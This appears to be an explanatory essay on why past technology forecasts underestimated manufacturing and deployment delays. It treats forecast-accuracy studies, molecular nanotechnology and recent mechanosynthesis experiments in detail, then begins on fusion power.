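# How past technology forecasts handled manufacturing and deployment, and what this means for AI risk arguments

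## What lies between a working principle and a technology in wide use?

Technology forecasts predict which machines, materials or programs will exist at a later date and how many people will use them. Governments use these forecasts to divide up research money, and companies use them to decide which factories to build. Many forecasts go wrong on the stage between the first working device and ordinary use. Practical constraints apply at this stage: build times, supply chains, unit costs, permissions and integration work.

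Writers often cite four technologies that fell short of expectations. Molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of complex products by machines that place atoms or molecules under programmed control, has not become a manufacturing method. Fusion power would generate electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join, but forecast dates for a commercial power station have repeatedly passed without one. Supersonic airliners carried paying passengers, but airlines bought very few of them. Expert systems, programs that perform a narrow task using rules taken mostly from human specialists, sold well in the 1980s, but most of the early ones later fell out of use.

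Forecasters can give practical constraints too little weight, as if factories and customers followed automatically from a successful experiment. They can also give them too much weight and dismiss a technology because of a cost or build time that engineers later reduce. Either error would distort arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence. A technology may also miss its forecast date without either error, because funding stopped, buyers did not want the product, a government refused permission, or the science was unfinished.

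### From physical possibility to diffusion

A technology is physically possible if the known laws of nature allow it to work. A phone battery with twice the usual charge is possible in this sense if some pair of materials can release that much energy per kilogram, even if nobody has built the cell. Engineers often grade maturity on a nine-step scale of "technology readiness levels", and an idea like this sits near the bottom. At level 2 in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, someone has named a practical application, but it is speculative and no experiment supports it.

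A proof of principle is an experiment showing that an effect or operation works, whatever its cost or speed. For solar panels, this came in the late 1870s, when experiments with selenium established that light can produce an electric current in a solid. Bell Laboratories did not make a silicon cell fit for practical use until 1954, according to *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018), a study of 13 products from the car to the LED light.

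A repeatable production process makes the same product many times, to the same standard and at an acceptable cost. The US Department of Defense has a separate ten-step scale for manufacturing maturity, because a weapon can pass its technical tests before anyone knows how to make it in quantity. At level 4 a laboratory can produce the technology, at level 8 a pilot line has run, and at level 10 a factory produces at the full rate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found billions of dollars of cost growth as weapons programmes moved from development into production (*DOD Can Achieve Better Outcomes*, 2010). It traced the problems to inattention to manufacturing during planning and design, poor management of suppliers, and a shortage of manufacturing knowledge among the department's own staff.

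A demonstration unit is the first full-scale version of a technology that engineers build to show that the parts work together as a system. If it is a power station or a factory, it is usually called a demonstration plant. A single trial wind turbine feeding the grid is one example. Gross and colleagues exclude such trial installations when they date a technology's arrival on the market.

The supply chain is the firms that deliver materials, parts and tools at the rate production needs. A bicycle maker with an excellent frame still cannot ship bicycles without tyres and chains. Lead time, the time between ordering a component or facility and having it in working order, matters a great deal. Under the DOD scale, a product counts as ready for even low-rate production only after an assessment shows that its supply chain is "established and stable".

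The compact fluorescent light bulb went from the laboratory to the shops in five years, while solar power took 37 years to get from Bell's cell to its first commercial units (units that customers pay to use) on the German grid.

Integration follows the sale. It is the work of fitting a technology into existing equipment, data, procedures and jobs, and keeping it working. A bank that buys a cash machine has to connect it to its account records, keep it full of notes and deal with swallowed cards. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users after it first becomes available. Video recorders took eight years to go from first sale to wide use in Britain, and cars took 46 years in the United States.

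Real projects don't follow these stages in strict order. Research usually continues long after sales begin, and engineers return to the design when problems arise in the factory. The stages are still a useful checklist, because leaving one out of a forecast amounts to assuming it takes no time.

### How the delays add up

Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2000 that a laboratory experiment will succeed by 2010, and the prediction is exactly right. The durations in this table are invented.

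| Stage | Years needed | Finished, if each stage waits for the one before | Finished, if the supply chain grows alongside the demonstration unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of principle | 10 | 2010 | 2010 |
| Repeatable production process | 4 | 2014 | 2014 |
| Demonstration unit | 6 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 2025 | 2019 |
| First commercial units | 3 | 2028 | 2023 |
| Integration and diffusion to wide use | 12 | 2040 | 2035 |

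Even with a perfect forecast of the experiment, anyone who took 2010 as the date of wide use would be wrong by 25 or 30 years. Faster research would not have shortened the later stages, so if the experiment had succeeded in 2005, wide use would have come only five years sooner.

Stages done in sequence take the sum of their durations, so the demonstration unit and the supply chain together take 6 + 5 = 11 years. Stages done in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, here six years. If the supply chain takes eight years instead of five, wide use is delayed by three years in the sequential schedule but by only two in the parallel one, because the supply chain had a year of slack. A three-year delay to the demonstration unit delays wide use by three years in both schedules. Overlapping the stages is riskier, though, because the company orders tools and signs suppliers before the demonstration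 unit has run, when the design may still change.

Actual durations are of the same order. Gross and colleagues measured the time from a prototype's first laboratory test to the year when the number in use reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years, and the times ranged from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. The four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. The researchers suggest that electricity generation may take longer because power stations last for decades, so owners replace them slowly, or because large units take time to scale up. For products still spreading, they had to treat the latest count as the peak, so some of the times are underestimates.

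The International Energy Agency similarly found that solar panels and electric-car batteries took about three decades to go from first prototype to commercialisation, as reported in Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020). Policy can also cause long delays. Efficient gas-fired power stations reached wide use in Britain within five years, but only after a 15-year moratorium on generating electricity from gas. A forecaster in the 1970s could have judged the engineering correctly and still got the date of wide use wrong.

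### Judging an old forecast fairly

Whether a forecast is judged correct depends heavily on the stage the technology must have reached. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about the year 2020. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. A forecast earned full marks if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in even experimental use anywhere in the world, whether or not anyone had built it in quantity. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, required the predicted event to happen near the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's time span. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would have counted as right if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Only 14% of their forecasts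 looking 11 or more years ahead passed. The two scores measure different things, but the collections also cover different subjects, so the marking rule cannot explain the whole gap.

Market size is an even harder test. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up sales, mostly for 2015, for all 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the magazine *Technology Review* picked in four annual lists between 2001 and 2005. Seven picks were too vague to grade. Of the other 33, four had markets above $10 billion and 14 had markets below $100 million. Many of those 14 would probably have passed a test that required only a working prototype.

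The military forecasts also suggest that slow manufacturing is not the only reason physical technologies fall short of expectations. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for this difference "far from obvious", but the test stopped short of volume production, so the difference must have arisen earlier, in the science or in building the first complete systems.

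The kind of statement matters as much as the test used to judge it. A prediction is a claim that something will happen by a certain date, and it is wrong if the date passes and the thing hasn't happened. A conditional plan describes what could happen if someone supplies the money, the staff or a missing discovery. If the funder then pays half, the plan's final date is untested, although its early stages may still show whether the planners estimated costs and build times well. A promotional claim is meant to win investors, customers or readers, and its date may never have been anyone's honest estimate. That makes it poor evidence of what engineers believed, though it is good evidence of what the public heard.

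Later readers easily blur these categories. Kott and Perconti did so deliberately to make their list uniform. Where a writer had said that a technology was possible by 2020 if research made enough progress, they recorded simply that it would be available. That is defensible in a study of averages, but it would be unfair to an individual writer. Most of the evidence that separates a plan from a promise is in the original document. It includes the conditions attached to the date, the audience, and what the writer stood to gain, though motives are harder to recover. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by a grant-making foundation, found that most long-range forecasting exercises gave forecasters weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and that many never stated how confident the forecasters were.

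Vague wording can make even a sincere prediction hard to score. In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) describes a study whose scorers marked this wrong, and a reader of the essay disputed the verdict. The disagreement is about which stage Heinlein was forecasting. He was right with decades to spare if "space travel" means a person in orbit, but wrong if it means journeys that ordinary people can buy.

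Someone who judges a technology too early will confuse being late with never arriving. Natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers, was on the magazine's 2001 list and still had a market of only $1–5 billion in Funk's data. The language models of the 2020s then made it a mass-market technology. A technology is late if it is still passing stages and people still want what it would do. It will never arrive if physics forbids it or if the need for it disappears during the delay, which can happen even when nothing is wrong with the machine. Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt (2024), in *Failed technology management*, give flying cars as a likely example of a disappearing need, because the automation they require could relieve traffic jams sooner if manufacturers put it into ordinary cars.

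Finally, people remember nanotechnology, fusion, supersonic airliners and expert systems partly because they disappointed, which makes them a biased sample. A historian who studies only disappointments will find practical constraints everywhere and miss the technologies that overcame the same constraints. Such cases can show how and at what stage a forecast fails, but not how often forecasts fail. Gross and colleagues left out failed technologies, so their sample has the opposite bias, and their median of 32 years describes only technologies that succeeded.

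One remedy is to choose the forecasters before knowing how they did. Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate forecasts. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%, though Asimov's correct predictions were the less obvious ones. The grading is partly subjective. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model re-score one Asimov article under the same system, and it agreed with the human graders on seven of ten matched predictions.

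Another remedy is to grade a complete list and then look for what it left out. Funk found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion by 2015 that the magazine had never picked, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablet computers. A collection of failed predictions would omit them because the magazine's staff never predicted them.

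## Why has molecular nanotechnology not become a way of manufacturing?

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. They choose which substances meet, but have much less control over where on a molecule the next reaction happens. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed using machines to hold the reacting parts and bring them together at a chosen spot. Making chemical bonds this way is called mechanosynthesis. A computer-controlled machine that repeated the operation often enough could build a large object with every atom in its planned place.

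Nobody has built a machine that manufactures this way on a useful scale. In 2026 a Canadian company used mechanosynthesis to place carbon atoms on silicon, two at a time, in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero. The result is a proof of principle for one kind of chemical step. Molecular nanotechnology missed its forecast dates before it reached the stages where factories, suppliers and customers usually cause delays.

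### Machines that build machines

Drexler called his basic machine an assembler. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his description of a factory smaller than a cell. Conveyor belts would carry parts between its machines, and arms on the outside would build copies of the factory. Drexler supposed that a complete self-copying system might contain a billion atoms and place a million atoms a second, so one copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

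The copies would make further copies. In ten hours the number of systems could double 36 times, turning one into 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. This growth is why the idea seemed so powerful. Once the first assembler worked, people could multiply their factories in hours, the machines would make parts for one another, and a product would cost little more than its raw material. The practical constraints that held back solar cells and cars for decades would hardly apply, and almost all the difficulty would lie in building the first assembler.

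Drexler later replaced the tiny self-replicating machines with a desktop factory in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). In the letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his earlier book, Drexler (2006) wrote that such machines would be needlessly complex and inefficient. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes an apparatus about the size of a microwave oven that would take in pure industrial chemicals and turn out products patterned in diamond and sapphire. Some of its machinery would make the smallest parts, and other robotic machinery would join them into larger ones.

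According to the 2006 letter, a 10-kilogram "nanofactory" would make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. The letter estimates that a laptop containing a billion processors would cost about ten cents, with raw materials at a dollar per kilogram. These figures still imply self-copying, because a factory that makes its own weight in goods within hours could also make a second factory.

Admirers and critics often confused the design in *Engines of Creation* with the one in *Nanosystems*. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler asked for the two books' proposals to be distinguished from each other and from other people's. The word "nanotechnology" added to the confusion because it had several meanings. According to MIT Technology Review, the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for precision machining to within a micrometre, and after 1986 many scientists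 applied it to coatings, particles and transistors that had nothing to do with assemblers.

*Nanosystems* is a work of exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to show that a device could exist before the tools to build it are available. This method can reveal that an idea breaks a physical law, but it can't show when a device will be built. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* points out that Drexler's conclusions are consistent with technology improving at today's pace for centuries before reaching the limits he described. They are also consistent with much slower progress.

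### The dates

In *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), Bayesian Investor interprets *Engines of Creation* as predicting assemblers within 30 years, by 2016, on the assumption that at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. On that reading, the forecast was closer to a conditional plan than a prediction. No government launched such a project, so the date was never properly tested.

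The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a less conditional forecast in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, according to *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay on Soft Machines by the physicist Richard Jones. Kurzweil gave a similar date in his endorsement of the 2006 edition of *Engines of Creation*, where he wrote that the roadmap to the full realisation of Drexler's concept was clear "over the next couple of decades". This forecast was wrong by a wide margin, since the experiments of 2026 are still several stages short of a factory.

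Drexler named no year in his 2006 letter, though he thought such abilities might arrive "sooner than most would expect". In 2013, the British science historian James Burke predicted that machines of this kind would be common by 2042, according to the Foresight Institute.

The Overcoming Bias essay offers a rough way to judge such dates. Its author guessed that the world had made 10–30% of the necessary progress in the 27 years since Drexler's first book. At a constant rate, all of it would take 90 to 270 years from the book's publication. The percentages are guesses and progress need not be constant, but anyone who accepts both assumptions should find 2042 very early.

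### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of the proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a ball-shaped carbon molecule. He published his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between him and Drexler.

Smalley argued that a reaction involves more than the one atom that changes places. Several neighbouring atoms move and share electrons with it at the same time, in a region about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. To control the reaction fully, a machine would need to hold all of them, but its manipulators would also be made of atoms and would be too thick to fit into that space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which a manipulator might be unable to release an atom it had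 picked up, because atoms tend to bond to whatever touches them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. In his designs, a tool carries a small reactive group of atoms and presses it against the workpiece. The machine controls where the two meet, and the strengths of the chemical bonds determine what happens next, as in any other reaction. He pointed out that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, guide reactions without gripping every atom.

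Smalley then asked what chemistry the machines would use. He wrote that enzymes work in water, and that living things do not make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would work dry and position molecules mechanically. Smalley remained unconvinced, because two molecules pushed together in the right place will often not do what the designer wants.

By the end, the disagreement between Drexler and Smalley had narrowed to whether any pair of chemical groups reliably reacts as intended, without water, when a machine presses them together. An experiment could answer this, but neither man had one to show. Drexler wrote in 2006 that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. That is a fair description of Smalley's argument about fingers, but his doubt about unwanted reactions also applied to Drexler's actual proposal.

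### The National Research Council's review

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, parts settle into place through random motion, as water molecules do when they freeze. The council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that self-assembly could be used this way. It also considered Drexler's more ambitious systems, which Congress had not asked about.

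The committee found molecular nanotechnology hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of its key ideas. Engineers could model the tools and components on a computer but could not build them. The committee wrote that calculating that a structure would be stable shows that it can exist, but "does not tell one how to build it". The calculations therefore did not amount to a research plan. The committee compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space rockets, which came about four decades before a rocket reached space.

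The committee's argument about errors applies to *simple* self-assembly, which has no means of correcting mistakes, but it is often applied more broadly. If each joint in an object has a small chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one fault grows roughly in step with the number of joints, until almost no finished object is free of faults. The committee added that real manufacturing systems can correct mistakes by restricting how parts move and by sorting and purifying them before the next stage. The argument therefore does not rule out mechanosynthesis if its designers can find and repair faults.

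The National Research Council also estimated that industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years if the smallest feature on a chip continued to halve about every five years. Chip factories in 2006 made features 90 nanometres wide, and eight halvings would reduce that to 0.35 nanometres. The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then, so chipmakers might lose their reason to keep shrinking features.

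The committee concluded that the speeds, error rates and energy efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Drexler welcomed the review and told Open Philanthropy (2014) that the committee had found no fundamental problem in his analysis. This is consistent with the committee's conclusion, because a design can have no known errors even if nobody knows how to build it.

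### Placing carbon atoms in 2026

Most attempts to move single atoms use a scanning tunnelling microscope. The instrument holds a sharp probe so close to a surface that electrons cross the gap, and it measures the tiny current. The operator moves the probe back and forth to build up an image that shows single atoms, and can also use the probe to push or pull them.

In 1990, researchers positioned single atoms for the first time, placing xenon on nickel. Freitas and Merkle report that sceptics considered writing a company's logo in xenon remarkable but very far from making solid objects of a chosen shape. Xenon atoms barely stick to the metal, whereas a solid part needs strong bonds. In the 1990s, other groups learned to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon with an electric current, and by 2004 Australian researchers had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites.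 The phosphorus arrives as a gas, so the operator chooses the site but does not hold the incoming molecule.

Holding the molecule was difficult because nobody knew exactly which atoms were at the end of the probe. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, solved this by reversing the usual roles of the probe and the surface (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025). Their probe ends in a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres wide, and they scatter tall, narrow molecules on the surface facing it. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the probe. Construction takes place on the flat end of the probe, with the molecules as tools.

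A tool molecule consists of a rigid cage with three legs that bond to the silicon. Its top has two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. Removing the iodine leaves the carbon highly reactive. In the first experiments, the team used this carbon to pull hydrogen atoms off the probe without applying a voltage. Calculations showed that the energy barrier shrinks and then disappears as the tool and probe approach each other, so the movement triggers the reaction. The tools removed one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, and it was the intended atom in 20 of those. In the remaining trial, the tool broke and the next approach went too deep, which stripped hydrogen from a large area.

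The company then turned to adding atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked at 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero) and used the following procedure:

1. The operator removes two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the probe with pulses of voltage. This exposes two reactive silicon atoms, while hydrogen still covers the rest of the surface.
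2. Away from the building site, the operator removes the iodine from a tool molecule.
3. The operator lines the tool up with the exposed silicon, sets the voltage to zero, and brings the two together. Each approach goes 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper than the last, and the operator takes a new image after each one.
4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. As the two sides separate, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair of carbon atoms stays on the probe.
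5. The operator moves to an unused tool molecule and takes an image of the result.

The team could also add a second pair of carbon atoms to a pair already in place, making a chain of four. They tested the method by making two such chains side by side in four steps.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
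| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Each row counts only attempts that began with a correctly prepared site. Multiplying the four yields gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

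The team identified the structures from their images, which closely matched simulations, and from how the image of each tool changed after the tool lost its carbon. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, another 2026 paper from the company, describes making carbon pairs on silicon from ordinary gases. The same arrangement forms, but the gas molecules land at random.

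The hydrogen layer mattered a great deal. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), used the same tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. The tool deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, or about 54%. The carbon settled in any of three arrangements, and the tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The team could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row.

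The researchers did find a reliable way to *remove* silicon. They shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom in its cage with carbon, which holds the two reactive carbon atoms more firmly. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

### What the experiments settle

The sticky-fingers objection is much weaker now that a tool has carried carbon to a chosen place and released it more than nine times out of ten. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond that has to break and the bond that has to hold differ in strength by only about 1%, so theory could hardly have settled in advance which would break. They found out by experiment. This supports the National Research Council's view that the field needed demonstrations more than further modelling.

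The crowding behind Smalley's fat-fingers objection now looks like a source of errors instead of a barrier. One tool was enough, and nothing had to hold the surrounding atoms, because the layer of hydrogen kept most of them from reacting. In nine of the 351 attempts, however, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site, perhaps because the molecule bends slightly. Smalley's broader worry about unwanted reactions also holds on bare silicon, where nearly half the attempts went wrong.

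His question about chemistry remains mostly open. The experiments show that one tool can add carbon to silicon and another can remove silicon. A nanofactory would need a set of reactions that can build thick, solid parts in several materials, including the parts of its own tools. Nobody has yet made a gear, a bearing or a tool by mechanosynthesis. Each tool molecule also works only once. Chemists make these molecules in advance by ordinary methods, and each one weighs about 19 times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers.

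CBN Nano Technologies wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has applied for patents on parts of this work. It also keeps the underlying data proprietary, which makes its results harder for other laboratories to build on.

### From 18 atoms to a gram

A yield of 93% is high for a new experiment but very low for a factory. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that *n* placements all succeed is 0.93ⁿ. This is about 52% for the nine placements in the X pattern and about 0.07% for a hundred placements, or one perfect pattern in about 1,400 attempts.

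Drexler's self-copying system of a billion atoms would need 500 million placements of two atoms each. If 93% of placements succeeded, the system would contain about 35 million faults. For an even chance of building one with no faults, the failure rate would have to fall from 7% to about 1.4 in a billion. A sensible design would tolerate some faults, as computer chips do, but placement would still have to become far more reliable.

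Error correction could close much of the gap. If the operator could notice and undo every failure, a yield of 93% would be good enough, because each placement would take 1.08 attempts on average. If checking and repair instead caught 999 of every thousand failures, a pattern of a hundred placements would come out perfect more than 99% of the time, but the billion-atom machine would still contain about 35,000 faults.

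Early forms of repair exist. *Passivation of dangling bonds on hydrogenated Si(100)-2×1* (2017) describes how to put hydrogen back on silicon where an operator has removed the wrong atom, so that the operator can erase a faulty pattern and rewrite it. Blue and colleagues used an extra tool to clear away stray silicon atoms. Some failures are harder to undo. In experiments by Barrera and colleagues, the broken tool stripped a large area, and the team had to coat the whole probe with hydrogen again.

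Speed is an even bigger problem than accuracy. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A tool that placed two atoms a second, without stopping or making mistakes, would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ years to place them all, which is nearly 60,000 times the age of the universe.

Even two atoms a second is probably too high an estimate. Cowie and colleagues don't report how long each placement takes, but their operator takes a new image after every small step of the approach. In the hydrogen trial that Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, the atom came off on the fourth approach. The microscope scans each image line by line, so one placement probably takes minutes.

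Removing hydrogen is much simpler than placing carbon, because the operator needs no fresh tool molecule for each atom, but it is also slow. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) estimates that a single tool would need more than 200 hours to write one square micrometre at a resolution of 0.768 nanometres. That area holds about 1.7 million spots, so each would take roughly 0.4 seconds.

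The next table shows how far speed and numbers would each have to improve. It assumes that every placement succeeds.

| Number of tools | Atoms per second for each tool | Time to place one gram of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 800 trillion years |
| 1 million | 2 | 800 million years |
| 1 | 1 million | 1.6 billion years |
| 14 trillion | 1 million | 1 hour |

Running many tools at once increases output in proportion to their number. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015) identifies the main obstacles as making large arrays of probes reliably and wiring them up. Inverted-mode microscopy adds the problem of alignment, because the flat end of the probe has to be almost parallel to the opposite surface. An array would need either separate alignment for each probe or probes all built to the same very fine tolerance.

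Drexler's proposal relied on self-copying because no conventional factory is likely to make 14 trillion probes. At his assumed speed, one machine would become 14 trillion after 44 doublings, in about 12 hours. At two atoms a second, a billion-atom machine would take about 16 years to make its first copy. Making a gram of product a year at that speed would require about 800 trillion machines, and reaching that number would take 50 doublings, or about 800 years. Self-copying therefore removes the usual limits on manufacturing only after someone has made the individual steps hundreds of thousands of times faster, and only if each copy is accurate enough to make the next.

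None of this rules out products that need very few atoms. Cowie et al. and the *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* both discuss electronic and quantum devices whose behavior can depend on the position of a few atoms. Manufacturers might earn money making such devices with a slow tool long before it could make anything by the gram, and those earnings could pay for faster tools.

Automation may also speed up the work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such software could spare operators much of the aligning and checking, but the microscope would still have to scan.

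### Money, difficulty or the wrong design

Richard Jones, whose Soft Machines essay looks back on Kurzweil's forecast, sorts the explanations for the delay into three groups: political, practical and conceptual.

The political explanation, which Drexler gives in its fullest version, is that established scientists blocked the work. The United States began a multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, and researchers working on particles and coatings competed for its money. According to Drexler, popular stories about swarms of tiny robots that eat the world embarrassed these researchers, so they dismissed everything connected with him. He writes that the initiative's organisers invited no speaker on molecular manufacturing and spent nothing on it, and that the subject was taboo in the United States for a decade.

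Later events partly fit this account. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the National Research Council's recommendation to fund research was missing from its report's executive summary and attracted little attention. A 2007 roadmap, prepared with several US national laboratories, also had little visible effect. Nanotechnology Now had published an essay warning that if influential people came to believe assemblers were impossible, they could delay the research by years or even decades.

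Jones does not find this convincing. Science has no central authority that could suppress an idea everywhere, and a young researcher who proved a Nobel laureate wrong would make their career. The quarrel was also largely American, and he asks why China has not developed molecular nanotechnology if it is easy. This is a good reply to the claim that the technology was easy and suppressed, but a weaker one to the claim that it was hard and underfunded, because a difficult project with a distant payoff can lack money in every country at once.

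Bayesian Investor explains the lack of funding without assuming hostility to the research. Private investors avoid projects that may take 10 to 20 years, and the inventor of the first assembler might keep little of the profit because customers would use early assemblers to design better ones. That leaves only governments to pay for the work, and the essay argues that the United States lost its ability to run such projects after about 1969.

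The Canadian experiments suggest that money did matter. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for them, and the 2025 paper has 60 authors, including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had earlier founded the Nanofactory Collaboration to work towards machines that build with diamond. This large, steadily funded team got results that scattered efforts had not. Earlier funding would probably have produced these results sooner, though nobody can say by how many years.

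The experiments would still have been hard. The researchers had to design and synthesise new molecules, build their own microscope parts, and learn how to prepare a clean probe. One of their early methods for making a probe took from a few hours to a month and gave unpredictable results. They replaced it with a silicon chip that they can clean by heating it to 1,200°C for five minutes. These problems support the practical explanation, that Drexler and his followers underestimated how hard the experiments would be. Jones listed six practical challenges in 2005 and saw little progress on them 20 years later.

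Most of the delay so far has come from the work of inventing the tools, which forecasters overlooked. The technology never came close to needing an ordinary supply chain or an approval process. Forecasters also assumed that self-copying would solve manufacturing, so they had little reason to estimate how long manufacturing would take to reach useful speeds without self-copying. This second mistake has not caused any delay yet, but it would have made the forecast dates wrong even if the first experiments had succeeded on time.

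The conceptual explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. He argued that living cells prove that molecular machines can work, but he then designed machines that resemble ordinary ones made very small. Jones replies that cells work because they use different principles from ordinary engineering. At their scale, in warm water, molecules are constantly knocked about, surfaces stick to each other, and the liquid stops anything moving as soon as it is no longer pushed. Cells exploit these conditions by using parts that assemble themselves and work by changing shape.

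Researchers who followed biology more closely have produced more. Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which scientists design strands of DNA that fold into planned shapes. By 2006, according to Drexler, they could design and make a structure of a million atoms in a working day. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecular motors. Research on delivering cancer drugs in self-assembling particles later provided the method that the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines use to get messenger RNA into cells. Chipmakers kept shrinking their circuits by conventional methods. All of these count as nanotechnology in the broad sense, and some are very widely used, but none is a general method of building solid objects atom by atom.

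Jones's argument is strongest against the tiny medical robots that Kurzweil imagined in the bloodstream, because they would have to work in warm liquid. It is weaker against a factory sealed in a cold vacuum, where the Canadian team has shown that rigid tools can do some of what Drexler described. But keeping a factory that cold and clean would be expensive, and nobody knows whether the method can work at room temperature. If rigid machinery works only near absolute zero, the design would be physically possible but impractical for making most things.

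Which of these explanations is right affects what could speed the technology up. Jones writes that many people in Silicon Valley expect advanced AI to develop molecular nanotechnology quickly. AI might help a lot if the main obstacles are too few researchers and the slow design of molecules and experiments. Jones doubts it would help much if the basic design is wrong, though a capable AI system might abandon that design and find a better one.

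## Why did fusion power miss the dates set for it?

Physicists first fused atomic nuclei in a laboratory in 1933, and the US government has paid for research into fusion power since 1951. As of December 2026, no power station was selling electricity from fusion.

Fusion power missed its dates for different reasons at different times. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists could not hold the hot fuel in place. In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government declined to pay for the machines in its own plan. Since 2006, the largest project, the international reactor ITER in France, has lost years to faulty parts and slow assembly.

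### What a fusion plant has to do

Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because this pair fuses at the lowest temperature. At about 100 million degrees Celsius, the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. No solid container can hold it, so a tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber. Inertial fusion instead crushes a tiny fuel capsule with lasers or other beams, so that the fuel fuses before it can fly apart.

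A fusion plant must confine the plasma and produce more energy than it uses. It must also make its own tritium, which is very rare in nature, by letting neutrons from the reaction strike lithium. Those neutrons carry about 80% of the reaction's energy and damage whatever they hit, so the walls must withstand them or be cheap to replace. The electricity must also sell at a price that covers the plant's cost.

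### Energy from the fuel and electricity from the plant

News reports of an "energy gain" usually refer to the fuel alone. The record belongs to the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which was built mainly to provide data on nuclear weapons. On 7 April 2025 its lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules (MJ) to a target and the fuel released 8.6 MJ, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. The target gain was therefore 4.13.

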